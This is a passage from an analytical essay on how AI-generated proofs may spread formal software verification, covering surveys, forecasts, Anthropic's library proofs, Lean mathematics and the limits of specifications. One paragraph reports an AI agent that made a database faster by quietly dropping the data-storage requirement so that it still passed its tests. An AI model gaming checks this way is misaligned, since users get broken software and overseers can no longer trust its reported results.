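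Kleppmann explains why verification is rare with a version of the threshold account. For most software, he argues, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them. Users also bear much of the cost of bugs, which gives developers even less reason to pay for proofs. He guesses that only a few hundred people know how to write such proofs.

Verification did spread where mistakes are very expensive or many people rely on the same code. SRI International (2025) reports that engineers now verify microprocessors, cryptographic libraries and real-time operating systems "almost routinely". A specialised field can therefore be far along its adoption curve while programmers in general have barely started using the technology.

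For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 people who work with verification and analysed 29 of the interviews. In 22 of those 29, the interviewee said that whether verification is worthwhile depends partly on how critical the software is. The table shows how many interviewees mentioned each of several obstacles. The last column is a judgement about what would happen if AI could write proofs cheaply, not a finding of the study.

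| Obstacle | Raised by (of 29) | Would cheap proofs remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Verification takes a lot of expertise | 19 | Mostly |
| Constructing the proof is one of the hardest parts | 12 | Yes |
| Someone has to maintain the proofs as the code changes | 12 | Probably, if AI can redo them |
| It works only where the requirements are well defined | 11 | No |
| The cost often outweighs the benefit | 10 | For more software than now |
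| Verified code has to work with unverified code | 8 | Only as the surrounding code gets proofs too |
| Requirements are hard to express formally | 7 | Partly |

The people in this sample are unusually committed to verification. Seventeen of the 30 help develop the tools they use, and 21 work in academia or the public sector. Programmers who tried verification and gave up, or never considered it, would probably name other obstacles.

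### The convergence claim

| Piece | When it became available |
|---|---|
| Proof assistants | From 1967, with Isabelle in 1986 and Rocq (then called Coq) in 1989 |
| A proof for a substantial working program | 2009, with seL4 |
| A large shared library of proved mathematics | Mathlib, which Lean's users began in 2017 |
| AI that writes proofs under an expert's guidance | 2025 |
| AI that writes proofs for many existing programs | 2026 |

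The early dates come from Hariharan's *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation* (2026). Kleppmann also points to demand, since he would rather have an AI prove that its code is correct than have people review it. Ammann (2026) makes a similar case in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, noting that AI agents can write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, while the ability to verify it hasn't kept pace.

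Language models often make mistakes, but Kleppmann points out that this hardly matters for proofs, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model can try again. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and a model gets each right half the time. Its chance of writing the whole proof correctly in one attempt is 1 in 2^1000. If it can check each step and retry until the step passes, it needs two attempts per step on average, or 2,000 in all. Without a checker, a person would have to find every error.

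Proof assistants had been ready for decades by 2025, so this case resembles cryo-electron microscopy, where one missing piece held the field back. Better language models supply both the missing piece and much of the new demand, so several independent advances did not have to coincide.

However, the costs of verification mostly add. Suppose that verifying a program costs 100, of which 80 goes on the proof and 20 on writing the specification and modelling the machine. If AI makes the proof a hundred times cheaper, the total falls to 20.8, about a fifth of the original. Even cheaper proofs could then save at most another 0.8.

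### Forecasts with dates

*Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) put dates on the convergence argument. It described a good outcome in which, during 2025, some groups would adapt Meta's Llama 4 model to generate verified software and hardware. Others would give it their existing code and receive provably secure replacements, and the world's software vulnerabilities would "rapidly disappear".

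| Step in the 2024 post | Date given | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A widely used version of Llama 4 that generates verified software | 2025 | In December 2025, experts still had to guide the AI and verification was still rare |
| Theorem proving at the level of a person with a PhD | About 2026 | Reached |
| A verified program from a specification in an afternoon | About 2026 | Possible for some programs |
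| Software vulnerabilities disappear | After the 2025 step | Anthropic found over 29,000 possible ones in six months of 2026 |

Goldhaber and Omohundro were roughly right about when AI would be able to prove things, but far too optimistic about how quickly anyone would use it to repair the world's software. However, they called the scenario a potential one, and Omohundro wrote under the post that the projects it proposed should happen, without predicting that they would.

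In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving put the chance above 80% for each of three results by the end of 2027: proofs for the clang and gcc compilers, a proof that Linux is memory-safe, and a proof for a whole chip. A compiler translates a programmer's code into machine instructions. Memory-safe code never reads or writes memory that it shouldn't.

Irving chose targets whose specifications are comparatively easy to state. A compiler should preserve what the original program does, a chip should follow its instruction manual, and memory safety means much the same for every program. Much of the remaining work is proof and modelling, although a compiler proof also needs an exact definition of the language. According to Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, dozens of incompatible formal definitions of C are in use.

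Researchers have already verified one realistic compiler, CompCert, for a subset of C. *Automatic Checking of Compiler Correctness with E-Graphs* (Chlipala, 2026) presents a tool that can automatically prove a compiler correct, even for a programming language that is new to the tool. This result makes Irving's forecast more plausible but doesn't settle it, because Clang and gcc contain millions of lines of code and many layers of optimisation.

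The 2024 post also proposed a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody could pick it mechanically. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a researcher at Anthropic, offered to bet against it, and Goldhaber staked $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless there is a verified design and at least three copies of the lock. If there are, experts have until the end of 2027 to try to pick it.

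Goldhaber needed about a 9% chance of winning to break even (1,000/11,000). He later wrote that his estimate had fallen below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant physical project to start within six months and none had. He didn't concede, but Hatfield-Dodds will probably win the bet at the end of this month. The result will mainly be evidence about proofs that depend on mechanical engineering, which are much harder to ground than proofs about code.

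### What AI has proved

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest effort so far, a collaboration with the company Theorem. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

It avoided most of the specification problem by starting from existing tests. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs to find crashes. The researchers automatically turned each test into a specification requiring the program to exit normally on every input up to 64 megabytes. An input of that size has about 500 million bits, so there are roughly 2^(500 million) possible inputs, too many to test.

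The proofs came to about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). That is 900 times as many as seL4 needed. At the seL4 team's rate of about 10,000 lines per person-year, writing them would have taken 18,000 person-years. This comparison overstates the AI's achievement, because machine-written proofs tend to be wordy. A typical program had 18,000 machine instructions and 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction. A line of C usually becomes several instructions, so the ratio per line of C would usually be higher.

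The guarantee is also much weaker than seL4's. The seL4 proof establishes that the kernel meets its specification, but most of Claude's proofs establish only that a program doesn't crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) notes that the proofs apply to 239 entry points into the libraries and to a mathematical model of a RISC-V computer running Linux. Most servers and laptops use x86 or Arm chips, for which the compiler produces different instructions.

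Claude went further in one case and proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression method, follows its published standard. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

Other groups have reported similar progress in 2026:

- The security company Zellic and its partner V12 produced what they believe is the first published proof covering a complete 64-bit x86 program running on Linux. Malte Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, says that the project combines leading AI models with expert guidance.
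- Researchers at Columbia University and the company CertiK proved 83 of 149 programs for graphics processors correct and exposed 38 bugs, as Sutter (2026) reports in *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean*.
- Engineers at Category Labs, which develops blockchain software, found that AI models often missed bugs in an ordinary review but caught them when asked to write a proof, according to Category Labs' *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026).

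Most of these reports come from companies that sell AI models or security services, so they are more likely to describe successes than abandoned attempts. The proofs are easier to trust because anyone with the files can run the checker.

The change came quickly. In June 2026, slides from Lean (2026) still described turning code and its specification into separate statements to prove as a step that "has not scaled so far" in proof assistants. The work on 123 libraries appeared four months later.

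### Mathematics checked in Lean

Mathematicians have a head start on programmers because a theorem is already a precise statement. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Thomas Hales (2026) lists theorems that now have formal proofs, including Fermat's Last Theorem, the best packing of spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions, and a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September OpenAI released a proof that solutions to these equations can break down in finite time, along with a Lean version, as John Cook (2026) notes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*.

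Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) reports that OpenAI published 722 papers with new results on 6 October, and that its models spent an average of three hours on each. That is about 2,200 hours in total, or roughly one person's working year. Around 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error, the kind of mistake a proof checker catches.

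In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Mitchell Taylor (2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can verify a paper in Lean. Kevin Buzzard, who published Taylor's post and has campaigned for Lean for years, wrote that he probably wouldn't have believed it in 2024.

### Who uses it

None of these achievements measures adoption. An AI company chose the 123 libraries and produced the proofs, so the proofs are evidence of what is possible. Adoption would require the libraries' maintainers to keep the proofs up to date, and nobody seems to have counted how many do. OpenAI's Lean code likewise reflects one company's policy, not the habits of mathematicians.

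The best direct evidence on use comes from *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 31 mathematics students and researchers in late 2025. Of the 27 who gave usable answers about what they wanted, 19 wanted AI to automate central parts of turning a proof into Lean, 18 wanted to keep strategic or creative control, and four never wanted to use AI.

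They also gave seven people six proofs each to write in Lean, three with any AI tools they liked and three without. Access to AI tools raised the chance of a correct answer by 30 percentage points, with a 95% range of 10 to 50. It had no clear effect on time. People took an estimated 7 minutes longer with AI, but the range ran from 44 minutes faster to 57 minutes slower.

Seven participants are too few to estimate a speed-up. Both the survey and the experiment predate the surge in AI agents that can work on a proof by themselves, and five of the seven used AI only for light help, such as finding a relevant theorem. The study is therefore a better record of how people worked just before the tools improved than of how they work now. It also concerns mathematics, where people don't have to invent the specification.

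*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse*, an essay on how AI could increase cybercrime, responds to several philanthropic organisations that asked how to pay for verification on a large scale. Kleppmann expects culture to become the limiting factor once the tools work, much as factories took years to reorganise around electric motors. A commenter on the 2024 post accepted that AI would do most of the proving, but had the same worry about programmers' habits and about upgrading physical infrastructure. Omohundro replied that programmers don't need to learn verification, only to realise that it matters and ask an AI to do it, but he suspected that this wouldn't happen until AI had caused disasters.

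### Writing down what you want

Kleppmann expects specifications to become the main difficulty as proofs get easier to produce, though he thinks writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand. Some practitioners in the study by Brugger and colleagues already found specification to be the bottleneck in 2025. One described the problem as getting the intention out of someone's head and into a form that others can read. Another said specifications are harder to understand than code, which makes them hard to review.

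*Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Ben Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a compression program written in Lean with a proof that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns exactly the original. As a specification, this property is correct but incomplete, because a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. A full specification also has to cover the file format, and perhaps how small the compressed file should be and how fast the program should run.

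Lorica also describes an AI agent that made a database six times faster by quietly dropping the requirement to store the data. The result passed its tests. If the specification had the same gap as the tests, the agent could have proved this version correct. An AI that optimises for passing a check is likely to find such gaps, so careful specifications become more important as proofs become easier to produce.

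Boris Cherny, who leads the development of Anthropic's coding tool, asked Claude to describe one of the company's own software packages in Lean and got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, consider this an excellent way to find bugs but point out that it doesn't establish that the package is correct. The AI wrote both the description and the proofs, so a person would still have to check that they match what users need. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification and benefits if people keep needing experts for this checking, but their distinction is sound.

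The same problem arises in mathematics. Xena advises readers to test AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and says that in many cases, including OpenAI's release, nobody has yet done this systematically. The checker confirms the proof of the formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement means the same as the theorem in the paper.

AI may also help with specifications. Kleppmann suggests that it could translate between formal and ordinary language, though some subtleties might be lost. Sometimes no one has to write a new specification, because existing material can serve as one, as with the fuzz tests in the Anthropic project or published standards such as the one for zlib. But many business programs have neither a standard nor a settled idea of what they should do, and verifying them may never be worthwhile.

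### The gap between the model and the world

Proofs about a program assume that the machine works as described. In the Rowhammer attack, which Omohundro cites, a program reads some rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. A proof that assumes memory keeps whatever a program last wrote there doesn't rule out this attack. Omohundro proposes extending the proof to the hardware by modelling the physics of the chip, and stating which kinds of attacker each guarantee covers.

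Hatfield-Dodds thinks the limits are more serious for grander aims, such as guaranteeing that an AI system is safe. He argues that safety depends on the whole system, including the people around it, and that nobody could specify safety for, say, a biology laboratory without also blocking legitimate research. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he broadly supports the narrower aim of using AI to build verified software, but doesn't accept it as a substitute for other work on AI safety. His objection therefore hardly affects forecasts like Irving's.

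Proof checkers can also be wrong. In 2026, Lean's developers fixed a soundness bug, an error that could let the checker accept a false statement, although Kleppmann had called it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker. Rechecking a proof with a second, independently written checker greatly reduces this risk.

### Cheap testing

The old methods are improving as well. Language models found under 20% of the security flaws in the CyberGym benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), which announces free scans for open-source projects.

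Better testing reduces how much a proof is worth. Suppose a program's bugs would cost $1 million if nobody looked for them. If testing prevents 60% of that loss, a proof that eliminates the rest is worth up to $400,000. If AI scanning prevents 90%, the proof is worth up to $100,000. In this example, the price of verification would have to fall by three quarters for it to stay as attractive as before.

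Methods that take little effort may do particularly well on logic bugs, where a program runs without crashing but breaks an unwritten rule, for example by letting one customer see another's account. No general test detects these bugs, and someone would have to write the rule down before proving that the program follows it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest worked best.

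Proofs have two advantages in return. First, a checker can accept or reject a proof without human help, whereas people have to check the reports that scanning produces. Anthropic had reviewed only about 6,000 of the 29,000 possible vulnerabilities it found, and it says that human capacity is the bottleneck. Second, a scan can't establish that no bugs are left, and an attacker needs only one. This matters most for code that millions of people use, where verification has always been most worthwhile.

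### Measurements that would show a shift

| Measurement | Starting point | Sign of a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects that rerun their proofs with every release | 123 libraries proved once, by outsiders | About 100 of the roughly 1,000 projects in OSS-Fuzz |
| Working time per verified line, including the specification | Half a day for seL4 | Minutes, on programs that their own developers chose |
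| Obstacles that practitioners name | Expertise came first in 2025 | Specifications come first |
| Mathematics papers with a checked proof | About 45% of OpenAI's release, but no general figure | A tenth of new papers by human authors |
| Errors that people later find in verified software | No systematic count | Few errors, mostly in unverified parts |

If every project in OSS-Fuzz eventually adopted verification, the first row would mark the start date. If fewer did, the start date would be earlier, because 10% of the eventual adopters would be fewer projects.

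For *The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (2020), Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol asked 130 experts 30 questions about the past, present and future of the field in research, industry and education. Asking the same questions again would give a rough comparison, but experts in formal methods tend to be enthusiasts, so a survey of ordinary programmers would better measure how far the practice has spread.

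The last row needs to give the cause of each error: a wrong specification, a wrong model of the machine, or a fault in the proof checker. If wrong specifications cause most of the errors, verification has the same weakness as drug screening with low predictive validity, and making proofs easier to produce won't fix it.
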